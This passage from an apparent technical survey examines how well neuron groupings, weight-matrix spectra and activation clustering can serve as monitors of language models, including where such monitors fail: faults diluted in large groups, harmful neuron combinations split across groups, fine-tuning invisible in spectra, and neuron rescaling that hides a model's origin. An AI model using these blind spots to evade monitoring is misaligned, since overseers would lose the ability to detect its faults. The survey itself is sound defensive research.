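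The objective is no help in choosing the number of groups either. When all blocks are the same size, B is proportional to 1/K², so going from 5 groups to 20 divides it by 16. On the 7B model, B fell by almost exactly that factor, from 145.2 million to 8.9 million, while accuracy rose.

A bigger problem for monitoring is that the method assigns every neuron to exactly one group and favours groups of equal size. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so 20 equal groups would have about 26,500 each. If six neurons in one group were each 5 standard deviations above normal, the group's average would rise by only about 0.001 standard deviations. That average would normally vary by about 0.006 even if the neurons were independent, and by more if they tend to rise and fall together, as the method intends. The change would therefore be lost in normal variation. Groups this large might reveal that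 a supposed translation request is activating the coding neurons, but they would hide a fault in a group as small as the "an" group.

The size of a neuron's output may also be the wrong basis for grouping. In the run with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by output size, without the gradient. The resulting groups covered 2.72% of prompts, slightly less than the false groups made by swapping members. This result comes from ablation tests on single predictions, which Yu and colleagues didn't run on their groups. Output size could still be good enough for recognising the topic of a whole prompt.

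*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025), an earlier study, grouped larger parts of the network. It linked blocks of weights in three Llama-based models to cognitive skills, using datasets that call for those skills, and then grouped the blocks with the Louvain algorithm. The groups had significantly different mixtures of skills, so they were not arbitrary. But training only the group linked to a skill gave no clearly better accuracy than training a random set of blocks of the same size, and training all the blocks worked best. A monitor that watches only the group linked to a skill may therefore miss the same skill elsewhere in the network.

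### Does a neuron have one job?

Putting each neuron in only one group works poorly if many neurons have several unrelated functions. Suppose a neuron helps with plurals on 600 prompts and with dates on 400, and the algorithm puts it in the plural group. The date monitor then lacks a relevant neuron. The neuron is also active on the 400 date prompts without the rest of the plural group, so the plural monitor may raise a false alarm on each one. Pooling groups from several resolutions helps a little because those groups can overlap.

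Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes one explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some neurons must respond to more than one. Polysemantic neurons can also exist without superposition. If two neurons represent two features along diagonal directions, both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, rotating the axes separated tasks that sets of neurons couldn't, which suggests that this happens in practice.

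In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the problem is much smaller than most researchers believed. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still unexplained.

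Cammarata's explanation is that a neuron's meaning branches out as the network learns. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and car fronts was for years a standard example of unrelated meanings. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape that both share.

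The improvement over earlier results is hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could explain only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. But the older figure counted only neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half of the variance in their output, a stricter test than having one main meaning. thezvi likewise warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, figures that also come from two different models.

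Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The definition of monosemanticity matters a great deal, because one neuron can pass some tests for it and fail others. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five tests that researchers use: whether a neuron responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. For a group monitor, a coherent set of inputs and a single causal role matter most. The "do it yourself" neuron may have one origin, but a monitor whose normal examples contained only "iy" words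 would still flag it on "do it yourself".

Even by Cammarata's definition, the figure is less reassuring for groups than for single neurons. If each pole independently has a 90% chance of having one main function, the chance that all six poles in a group do is only 53%.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs. If so, it is sound to count which neurons matter together on each prompt, but a mistake to then force each neuron into one group during clustering. Letting groups overlap would address this.

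Arora and colleagues' work on circuits gives a more practical reason to use neurons. They tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". When they left about 200 MLP neurons intact and fixed the others at their average outputs, the model's preference for the correct verb was almost unchanged. They needed about 100 times as many components when they instead used each MLP's output vector, where the second weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. A small group of neurons can therefore control a behaviour even if some of them have more than one meaning.

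Arora and colleagues also traced how the model's instruction-following version answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 influential neurons. They picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, left out the other 234, and sorted the 23 by hand into six groups with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group didn't. They say the field still needs a principled way to cluster the neurons in a circuit.

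Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron represented only one concept. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. Separate monitors can miss this combination, because if the two neurons are in different groups and each group is within its normal range, neither monitor raises an alarm. One remedy would be to record which groups are normally active together and flag unusual pairs, using the same z-score as for neurons. But the 5,281 groups that Shilov and colleagues labelled form about 14 million pairs. Many harmless pairs would be too rare to appear in the normal data, so they would look as suspicious as harmful ones.

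## Grouping weight matrices by their spectra

An engineer can group weight matrices using only their singular values, by comparing each matrix's values with those of other matrices and of random matrices. Grouping neurons requires more information, either a map of their connections or recordings of the network as it runs.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

Suppose a matrix W has the rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). It turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 0), which is 2.83 times as long, and turns (1, −1) into (0, 2), which is 1.41 times as long. It stretches inputs in every other direction by a factor between these two. These two factors are the matrix's singular values, and their squares, 8 and 2, are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. For a large matrix, a histogram of these eigenvalues shows whether the matrix stretches a few directions much more than the rest or many directions by similar amounts.

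Before training, a weight matrix usually contains random numbers, and the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the histogram to expect. Let W have N rows and M columns, with Q = N/M at least 1, and let its entries be independent with mean 0 and variance σ². When the matrix is large, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N have the density

ρ(λ) = Q√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ)

between two edges, and practically none lie outside them. The edges are

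λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)²

With four times as many rows as columns and a variance of 1, 1/√Q is 0.5. The edges are therefore 0.5² = 0.25 and 1.5² = 2.25, and an eigenvalue of 6, well above the upper edge, is a sign of learning. The upper edge is sharp, since in a random matrix of 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns the largest eigenvalue typically differs from 2.25 by only about 0.01.

The test needs a good estimate of σ², which is normally the average of all the eigenvalues, but training distorts this average. Suppose 95% of the eigenvalues still average 1, but training has raised the other 5% to an average of 21. The overall average is now 2, which doubles the upper edge to 4.5, so the test would classify a learned eigenvalue of 4 as random. Fitting the law only to the bulk, the crowded part of the histogram, corrects this.

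A learned change must also be fairly strong to show up in the eigenvalue histogram. If training adds one direction to a random matrix, an eigenvalue leaves the random range only if that direction's eigenvalue without the noise exceeds σ²/√Q. In the example that limit is 0.5, so a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.4 leaves the histogram looking random, no matter how much it affects the network's output.

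### The "5+1 phases"

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney used this comparison to build the first taxonomy of weight matrices by spectrum. It has five phases, ordered by how far the spectrum has moved from that of a random matrix, plus a sixth for matrices that training has damaged.

| Phase | What marks the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur law fits all the eigenvalues |
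| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues lie at or just beyond the upper edge |
| Bulk+spikes | The bulk looks random, but one or more eigenvalues lie well above it |
| Bulk-decay | The bulk has no sharp edge and fades into a tail of larger eigenvalues |
| Heavy-tailed | No random bulk fits, and the density falls slowly over a wide range |
| Rank-collapse (the "+1") | Many eigenvalues are zero |

LeNet-5, a digit recogniser from the 1990s, has a layer in the bulk+spikes phase. The bulk of eigenvalues for that layer's 2,450 × 500 matrix ends near 3.5, a few eigenvalues lie beyond it, up to 5, and separate spikes reach about 25. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the spectra of all three fully connected layers lack a clear edge. Martin and Mahoney found heavy tails in nearly all the larger networks they examined.

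They also produced every phase in one small image classifier. Reducing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 500 to 2 moved its layers from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images also rose. Rank-collapse appeared only when they penalised large weights extremely heavily.

The spectra changed continuously as the batch size fell, so the phases look more like ranges on one scale than separate groups. Martin and Mahoney also drew the boundaries largely by eye, and chose σ² the same way for the pretrained networks. Two engineers could therefore put the same matrix in different phases, which makes the phases a poor basis for separate alarms. A number would be easier to monitor, such as the ratio of the upper edge to the largest eigenvalue, which comes from the same work. This ratio is 1 for a random matrix, 0.375 in the example with an eigenvalue of 6, and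 about 0.14 for the LeNet-5 layer.

### Fitting the tail exponent

The measure that caught on was a different one, the exponent α of a power law λ^(−α) fitted to the largest eigenvalues. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Given a cut-off λ_min and the k eigenvalues above it, the standard estimate is

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

Martin and Mahoney used a procedure that tries many cut-offs and keeps the one with the closest fit. A simpler method, the Hill estimator, fixes k in advance and uses the next eigenvalue down as the cut-off.

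Suppose the four largest eigenvalues are 16, 8, 4 and 2. With k = 3, the cut-off is 2, the logarithms add up to ln 64, or 4.16, and α is 1.72. With k = 2, α is 1.96, and with k = 1, it is 2.44. Real matrices have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, so the estimate is steadier, but it still depends on the choice of range. Martin and Mahoney warn that their fitting procedure works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5.

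The exponent α attracted interest because it seemed to measure a network's quality without test data. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) links smaller exponents to better performance on new data. In its sample of nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 network designs, 70% to 80% of the matrices had an α between 2 and 4, and another 10% to 20% had an α below 2.

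Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, derived the exponent from a physics-style theory of learning. In that theory, an α of 2 marks ideal learning, and lower values mean that a layer is overfitting, or memorising its training data. They checked the theory's assumptions on a small three-layer network and compared its quality measures with α in large pretrained models. An alarm set at 2, as the theory suggests, would go off constantly on models that work well if 10% to 20% of the matrices in published networks are below 2.

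### Is the tail a power law?

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested whether a single exponent α describes the tail by calculating α separately in successive stretches of it. A power law would give about the same value in each stretch, so a plot of the values would have a flat section. The plot for their main example, a classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, has no flat section. They also found no evidence of a power law in most of the other networks they examined.

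Those networks included AlexNet and VGG-19, which Martin and Mahoney had described as heavy-tailed. The disagreement comes partly from the tests. Martin and Mahoney compared a power law with four other curves and found that either it or a truncated version fitted best in every layer, but the best of five curves can still fit badly.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), who support the heavy-tail theory, have since accepted in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that other distributions can have tails that data can't distinguish from a power law. Their model predicts a truncated power law for weight matrices, with a density proportional to λ^(−α)e^(−βλ). On logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve is −(α + βλ). If α is 2 and β is 0.1, the apparent exponent is 2.1 at λ = 1, 3 at λ = 10 and 5 at λ = 30. Such a tail lacks the flat section that Thamm and colleagues looked for, and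 the fitted exponent depends on where the fit starts.

The model also accounts for the five phases with a parameter for how strongly neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other. As a matrix gains structure, the parameter falls and the tail grows heavier, which again suggests a continuous scale.

A monitor can track α even if the power law is false. If it always fits the same part of the same matrix's spectrum, a jump in α still means the spectrum has changed. The dispute matters when an engineer compares α between matrices or treats a fixed value such as 2 as a sign of good training.

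Tail exponents are especially hard to compare between models of different widths, because the fit needs a cut-off. The top 100 eigenvalues are 10% of the spectrum of a matrix with 1,000 eigenvalues, but only 2.5% for one with 4,000. Using a fixed percentage instead changes how many eigenvalues the fit includes. Partly for this reason, *NerVE* (2026), a method for studying the spectra of activations, avoids tail exponents. It measures how much of the total the leading eigenvalues account for, which needs no cut-off.

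### The effect of a matrix's shape

The Marchenko-Pastur law depends on Q, so matrices of different shapes have different spectra even before training. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* that this effect of shape distorts α. Their example is the last layer of an image classifier with 100 classes, a 512 × 100 matrix. Its elongated shape squeezes the eigenvalues together, which raises α and makes a well-trained layer look poorly trained.

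Under the law, when k is half the number of eigenvalues, a common choice, the Hill estimator gives an α of about 2.1 for a large square random matrix and about 3.5 for a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns. Both values are in the range where most trained layers fall, although neither matrix has been trained. A k-means clustering on α could therefore sort matrices by shape, and the clusters could be mistaken for differences in training.

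Hu and colleagues cut each matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns, pool the eigenvalues of all the blocks and fit one exponent to the pool. With the corrected exponents, they made better choices about how much to prune from each layer. For monitoring, however, the correction can hide learned directions, because a small block contains less of each one. In the four-to-one example, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.8 stands out from the noise in the full matrix. In a block with half the rows and half the columns, its eigenvalue would typically be about 0.4, below the limit of 0.5, so it would no longer stand out.

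Comparing matrices only with others of the same kind and shape avoids the problem without cutting the matrices into pieces, which is a good reason to give each kind of matrix its own reference values.

### Grouping attention heads

One taxonomy groups attention heads by spectrum using k-means. It needs no prompts and covers models from the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families.

The taxonomy uses the product of each head's query and key matrices, W_Q W_Kᵀ, which determines which tokens the head attends to. In Llama 3.1 405B, each head's W_Q and W_K have 16,384 rows and 128 columns, so the product is a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. Computing its singular values directly would take a lot of computation, but at most 128 of them can be nonzero, which allows a shortcut.

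Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Writing both matrices this way turns the product into U_Q M U_Kᵀ, where

M = Σ_Q V_Qᵀ V_K Σ_K

M is only 128 × 128, but it has the same non-zero singular values as the full product because U_Q and U_K preserve lengths. For example, if W_Q is the single column (3, 4, 0) and W_K is the single column (0, 0, 2), their full product is a 3 × 3 matrix, but M is just the product of the columns' lengths, 5 × 2 = 10.

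The grouping then has four steps:

1. Square each head's singular values and divide them by their average.
2. Count the results in a histogram with 24 bins, scaled to have an area of 1.
3. Run k-means on the histograms with six groups.
4. Average the histograms in each group and fit a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(a−1)e^(−x/θ). The shape a and the scale θ then describe the group.

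The fits look good. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the average histogram and the fitted curve is typically between 0 and 0.1, where 0 is a perfect match.

That result is limited evidence about the groups. The curves fit group averages, and averaging many jagged histograms gives a smooth one, so a curve can match the average without matching any single head. The two fitted numbers, a and θ, also carry little more information than one, because step 1 gives every head an average of 1 and the average of a gamma distribution is aθ, so θ has to be close to 1/a.

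The taxonomy has no baseline from random weights, but random-matrix theory gives a rough one. If W_Q and W_K held independent random numbers, the scaled eigenvalues in Llama 3.1 405B would form a narrow hump around 1, with a variance of about 2 × 128/16,384, or 0.016. A gamma distribution with a shape of 64 has the same mean and variance, and its divergence from the hump would be well under 0.1, so a good gamma fit is not evidence of training. The shape parameter could still be informative, but its value for random weights depends on the model's width. With activation vectors of 1,024 entries and the same head size of 128, it would be about 4.

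The number of groups is also arbitrary, because 24 bins and six groups were chosen to make the plots clearer. All these models rotate the query and key vectors according to each token's position before comparing them. The plain product omits this rotation, so it is exact only when a token is compared with itself, and it could misdescribe a head that attends to the previous token.

A second version of the taxonomy is based on how simple statistics of the spectra, averaged over the heads in each layer, vary with depth. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, layers 33 to 48 have unusually few extreme eigenvalues. In Mistral 7B, the spread of the eigenvalues falls almost steadily from the first layer to the last. A statistical test found that values in neighbouring layers are related, but this doesn't establish that the layers form groups, because neighbouring values would also be related if they changed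 steadily with depth and had no boundaries between them.

Most importantly, nobody has checked whether the six groups of heads do different things. The taxonomy paper proposes, as a next step, measuring how directly each group affects the model's output. For now, the groups are a compact description of the heads, and there is no evidence that monitoring each group separately would catch anything extra.

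### Small singular values and kinds of matrix

Most work on spectra concentrates on the largest values. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found departures from the Marchenko-Pastur law among the smallest singular values as well as the largest in the language models BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B.

To check that these departures reflected learning, they compared each matrix's singular vectors with the main directions of variation in the activations entering it. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the overlap was above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The overlap expected by chance in 768 dimensions is little more than 0.1. The overlap was much lower in the middle of the spectrum, where the law fits.

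The kinds of matrix differed in similar ways across the three models. The Q, K and V matrices had many large outliers, while the O matrix stayed close to random. The MLP matrices often had outliers at both ends, though Llama's down-projection, the matrix that compresses the MLP's output, had none at the small end. A monitor that applied the standards for a Q matrix to every matrix would report the O matrices as untrained. This is better evidence for separate treatment than the head taxonomy, because the groups are known in advance and the difference recurs in three separately trained models.

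Staats and colleagues then divided the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal parts, from largest to smallest. They set one part to zero in all matrices of one kind and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth made predictions much worse for every kind of matrix. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth worsened predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle.

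Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) made the small singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest tenth of the values beforehand hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. The 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

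A monitor based on α would miss this, since the exponent depends only on the larger eigenvalues. The lower edge is also easy to check when a matrix isn't square. In the four-to-one example, an eigenvalue of 0.05 is as clear a departure from randomness as one of 6. For a square matrix the lower edge is 0, so no eigenvalue can fall below it.

Matrices whose spectra look random are still worth monitoring. Thamm and colleagues describe a network trained to imitate another network whose weights are random. If the imitation is perfect, the network has learned all its weights, but its spectrum looks random. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier whose first two layers stayed at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained version. In both networks, they removed singular values from those two layers until 80% of the total was gone. The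 fully trained network kept an accuracy of 50%, while the other fell to chance because its later layers had come to depend on the exact random values in the first two.

### Following a model through training

Spectra change a great deal during training, so it is natural to use them to monitor the stage of training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, tried to do this with a single matrix. They trained three small transformers, with 9.6 to 19.2 million parameters, to translate English into Chinese. Of the attention matrices they tracked, the V matrix in the first layer had the spectrum with the clearest and steadiest heavy tail.

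Its fitted exponent and cut-off went through three stages over 205 passes through the data: large swings, then the formation of a stable heavy tail, then a plateau. He and colleagues use this to decide, without a separate validation set, when to stop training. They measure the largest gap between the observed spectrum and the fitted power law, and subtract it from a threshold that shrinks as the tail includes more eigenvalues. Under their rule, training stops when this difference is largest.

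An engineer can recognise a maximum only after it has passed, so in practice the rule selects a saved copy of the model. The evidence for a power law is also weak. He and colleagues compared it only with an exponential curve, which falls off so quickly that many other heavy-tailed distributions would also fit better. The test covers only one task, with models thousands of times smaller than the ones companies now deploy.

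### Spectral signatures of whole models

In the largest study of this kind, *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) group whole models by the exponents of their weight matrices. They calculate the exponent α for seven kinds of matrix in every layer, using the Hill estimator on the larger half of the eigenvalues. This gives a signature of 224 numbers for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. To compare two models, they rank the layers by α for each kind of matrix, correlate the two rankings, and average the seven correlations. A score of 1 means that the two models' layers have the same ranking for every kind of matrix.

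This design avoids some of the problems with α. The ranking compares matrices only with others of the same kind, which normally have the same shape, and it doesn't require a true power law. The score also stays the same when neurons change order or a whole matrix is multiplied by a constant.

Zhang and colleagues collected 128 models that other developers had derived from eight base models, and assigned each one to the base with the most similar signature. They assigned 126 of the 128 correctly (98.44%). The errors were mainly between closely related models, such as versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B.

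The signature hardly changes after pretraining. In one training run, the pattern of exponents across layers settled after about 16,000 steps. The table gives several models' similarity scores to a base model, which was Llama 2 7B except in the rows for reinforcement learning and merging.

| Model | Relation to the base | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Six fine-tuned versions | Derived | 0.97–0.99 |
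| Three models after reinforcement learning | Derived | 0.99 |
| Random noise added, as large as the weights' own spread | Derived | 0.97 |
| 30% or 50% of weights removed | Derived | 0.89 |
| Three models merged into one | Derived | 0.80–0.87 |
| 70% of weights removed | Derived | 0.40 |
| Original Llama 7B | Trained separately | 0.92 |
| Five other models | Trained separately | 0.60–0.77 |

No single threshold separates the derived models from the others, because the original Llama 7B scores higher than the merged and pruned models even though Llama 2 was trained separately from it. Finding the closest of several candidates works well, but a high score alone doesn't prove descent. This also applies to Pangu-Pro-MoE, whose most likely source, judging by its signature, is Qwen2.5-14B. Their similarity is 0.91, far above the 0.30 for the older Qwen1.5-14B but slightly below the score for the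 separately trained Llama models.

The noise result counts against using the signature to detect damage. Adding that much noise reduced a similarity score based on activations from 0.99 to 0.69, so the model was processing text differently, but the spectral score barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues also used signatures to predict benchmark scores for 499 models, by averaging the scores of the three models with the most similar signatures. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average error was 1.95 percentage points. This doesn't show that α measures quality, because those three models will often be related to the model being predicted, and related models tend to have similar scores. A test within two Llama families is more convincing, because the predicted ranking agreed with the real one more than chance would explain in seven of eight combinations of family and benchmark. The exception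 was MMLU for models based on Llama 2 13B.

The paper also describes layers with large exponents as over-trained, which reverses the usual meaning of α. In its own training curves, α falls as the model learns, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues, who associate large exponents with too little training.

### What a spectral monitor can and can't notice

*Random matrix theory and modern machine learning* (Mahoney, 2025) lists questions that weight spectra might help answer, such as whether a model would benefit from longer training and whether later modifications have damaged it. The evidence supports some of these uses better than others. A spectrum can show that a layer has barely changed from its initial state, a signature can usually identify a model's closest relative, and the removal of 70% of the weights is easy to detect.

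Ordinary fine-tuning is much harder to notice in the exponents, since every fine-tuned version scored at least 0.97. An engineer who has the original weights can find the change more easily by subtracting them from the new ones. If fine-tuning adds one direction with an eigenvalue of 0.4 to the four-to-one matrix, the spectrum of the new matrix still looks random, but the difference between the matrices contains only that direction. The detector for malicious LoRA adapters by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues benefits from this because an adapter is already a separate change to the weights.

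Someone who wants to hide a model's origin could also alter its spectra by rescaling the weights of individual neurons by different factors, in ways that leave the output unchanged. This would generally change α, whereas scaling a whole matrix by a single factor, as Zhang and colleagues tested, does not.

A spectral monitor cannot distinguish a harmless question from a request for help with a crime, because its score depends only on the weights, which are the same for both. The spectrum therefore needs checking only when the weights change. For Llama 2 7B, calculating the full signature took 337 seconds on one graphics card.

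## Checking whether activations have the assumed structure

A monitor that groups activation vectors can react to a single input, unlike a spectral monitor, but it works well only if the activations have a suitable structure. The usual design assumes that the vectors form separate clusters, that each cluster is roughly Gaussian, that each cluster varies along only a few directions, and that no small set of coordinates dominates the distances between vectors. An engineer can test all four assumptions on harmless data before building the monitor.

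### Do the vectors form separate clumps?

K-means divides data into groups even when the data form a continuum, and the anomaly scores then depend on where the boundaries fall. Suppose normal vectors lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. With four groups, each group covers a quarter of the circle, and its centroid is 0.90 from the circle's centre. A normal vector on the boundary between two groups is 0.73 from the nearest centroid. A vector halfway between the circle's centre and the midpoint of one group's arc is only 0.40 from the nearest centroid. It therefore gets a lower anomaly score, even though no normal vector is within 0.5 of it.

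Some concepts may form a continuous curve instead of separate groups. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week probably form a curve and not seven unrelated directions. Researchers can check any two groups the same way, by writing inputs that fall between them and seeing whether the vectors fill the gap.

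There are also general tests for clumps. The Hopkins statistic uses two totals. The first, w, adds up the distances from sampled data points to their nearest neighbours. The second, u, adds up the distances from random locations in the same region to their nearest data points. The statistic is

H = w / (u + w)

According to *Group Communication Analysis* (2018), a value of about 0.5 or more indicates random data, and a value near 0 indicates clumps. Some software reports 1 − H instead, so interpreting a value requires checking which version the software uses.

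The weakness of this test is that "random" means spread evenly over the region, so a low H rules out an even spread but not a single clump. For example, H is about a third for 10,000 points from a single round Gaussian in 100 dimensions, because the points are much closer to each other than to random locations.

The dip test and the Silverman test check whether a list of numbers has more than one peak. The dip test measures how far the data are from the closest single-peaked distribution, and the Silverman test measures how much smoothing it takes to leave only one peak. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) applies both to the distances between all pairs of points, since clumps produce short distances within groups and long ones between them. In its simulations, both tests almost always detected clumps in clumped data. On data without clumps, the dip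 test was always right and the Silverman test was right more than 95% of the time. When the simulations added outliers to data without clumps, the dip test was unaffected, but the Silverman test counted the outliers as small groups. The Silverman test is therefore the better choice if a rare kind of harmless input should have its own group.

Both tests lose power in high dimensions if they use pairwise distances. For example, two round groups in 100 dimensions might have a standard deviation of 1 on each axis and means 4 apart. Distances within a group then average about 14.1 and distances between the groups about 14.7, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases. The two peaks in the distribution of distances merge into one, although the groups barely overlap. It works better to project the vectors onto the line through the two centroids and run the dip test on their positions along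 it. This test needs vectors that the clustering didn't use, because in many dimensions k-means can find a line along which the data it was fitted to split by chance.

*Clusterability test for categorical data* (2023) points out that clusterability tests require numerical data, so an analysis of on/off activation patterns has to start from a distance measure designed for categories.

The silhouette is just as hard to interpret in high dimensions. The two well-separated groups in the 100-dimensional example would score only about 0.04, so a low silhouette doesn't rule out separate groups. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) used k-means to sort the vectors that language models store for their tokens, with 16 groups for one vocabulary and 15 for another. The silhouettes were 0.050 and 0.057. Scores like these should be compared with those from a null model that has the same number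 of dimensions.

### What researchers have found in real networks

Activations cluster most clearly in networks trained on labels. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, found that in image classifiers the class averages gradually separate from the variation within classes as depth increases. A monitor with one group per class is therefore better justified in a late layer than in an early one.

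Language model activations form clumps too, but many of these clumps each correspond to a single word. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026), nearly all of a token's nearest neighbours in the early and middle layers were other occurrences of the same word. In the last layers, for text with a varied vocabulary, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, still about a thousand times the share expected by chance. A monitor with 50 groups has to merge many of these clumps, and in an early layer it may mostly detect unusual vocabulary.

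In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) modeled the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 Gaussians. Some Gaussians were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a broad theme such as film genres. With more Gaussians, most of Gemma's became narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000. The two models need different numbers of groups for the same job, so an engineer can't copy the number from one to the other.

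Neighbouring Gaussians often had related meanings. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 Gaussians with their three nearest neighbours and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate Gaussians within a larger region for emotions. A mixture that divided a continuous region into tiles would produce this pattern. The spacing of the Gaussians also depended on how training was initialised. The average distance between centroids was 108 when training started from k-means, 144 from random activation vectors and 72 from random numbers.

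HDBSCAN also left most of Okcu and colleagues' reasoning sentences ungrouped. These results support the view that language model activations have local structure, but not that they form a few clumps separated by empty space.

### SAEs and clustering as ways to compress activations

Another way to look for clumps is to measure how well clustering compresses activations. K-means replaces each vector with its nearest centroid, whereas an SAE reconstructs it from many features. If most of the variance lies between clumps, the nearest centroid should approximate each vector almost as well as the SAE does.

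One informal experiment compared k-means with SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. With as many centroids as the SAEs had features (about 4,000 or 16,000), k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance, while the SAEs often explained more than 90%. An earlier version of the result put k-means as high as 90%, but it used a different definition of explained variance from the one in the SAE benchmark. One replication of the k-means result, on a Pythia model, reached only 60%. Another, on GPT-2 with 3,072 centroids, reached about 87%, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active features.

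These figures don't show that the activations form clumps. In a rough check with unverified code, the experimenter found that centroids explained 70% to 85% of the variance in random data. That data can't have been Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, because by an information-theoretic bound, 16,384 centroids can explain only about 4% of the variance of such data in 512 dimensions. The variance must have been concentrated in a few directions. If one coordinate holds 80% of the variance, centroids spaced along it will explain nearly 80%, even if the data form a single clump. The right baseline is a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, but the experiment doesn't report a checked result for one.

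The same objection applies to SAEs, so explained variance alone can't show which description is right. In practice, SAEs need fewer features than k-means needs groups when properties combine. If text can be in any of 10 languages and on any of 10 topics, an SAE needs 20 features, while k-means needs 100 groups, each with about a hundredth of the data.

Shafran and colleagues' mixture is a compromise, because it describes a vector by both its group and its position within that group. They tested whether they could find the part of an activation that carries a given fact, such as the continent a city is in, and change the model's answer by replacing that part. The mixture beat SAEs on all eight combinations of task and model. On Gemma, it scored 85.7% for continents, compared with 71.7% for the SAE.

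Shafran and colleagues found that the centroids alone did as well as the full mixture for continents. But for the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centroids reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%. A monitor that recorded only which group a vector belongs to would miss that kind of information.

### Is each group Gaussian?

A Mahalanobis distance gives reliable tail probabilities only if the group's activations are close to Gaussian. The quickest check is to look at the vectors' lengths. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix C, the average squared length is |μ|² plus the sum of C's diagonal entries. In many dimensions, the length stays close to the square root of that value. With 1,024 independent axes, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average length is about 32, and about 99.7% of vectors have lengths between 30 and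 34. When a few directions hold most of the variance, lengths vary more, so the right comparison is with the lengths of random vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussian.

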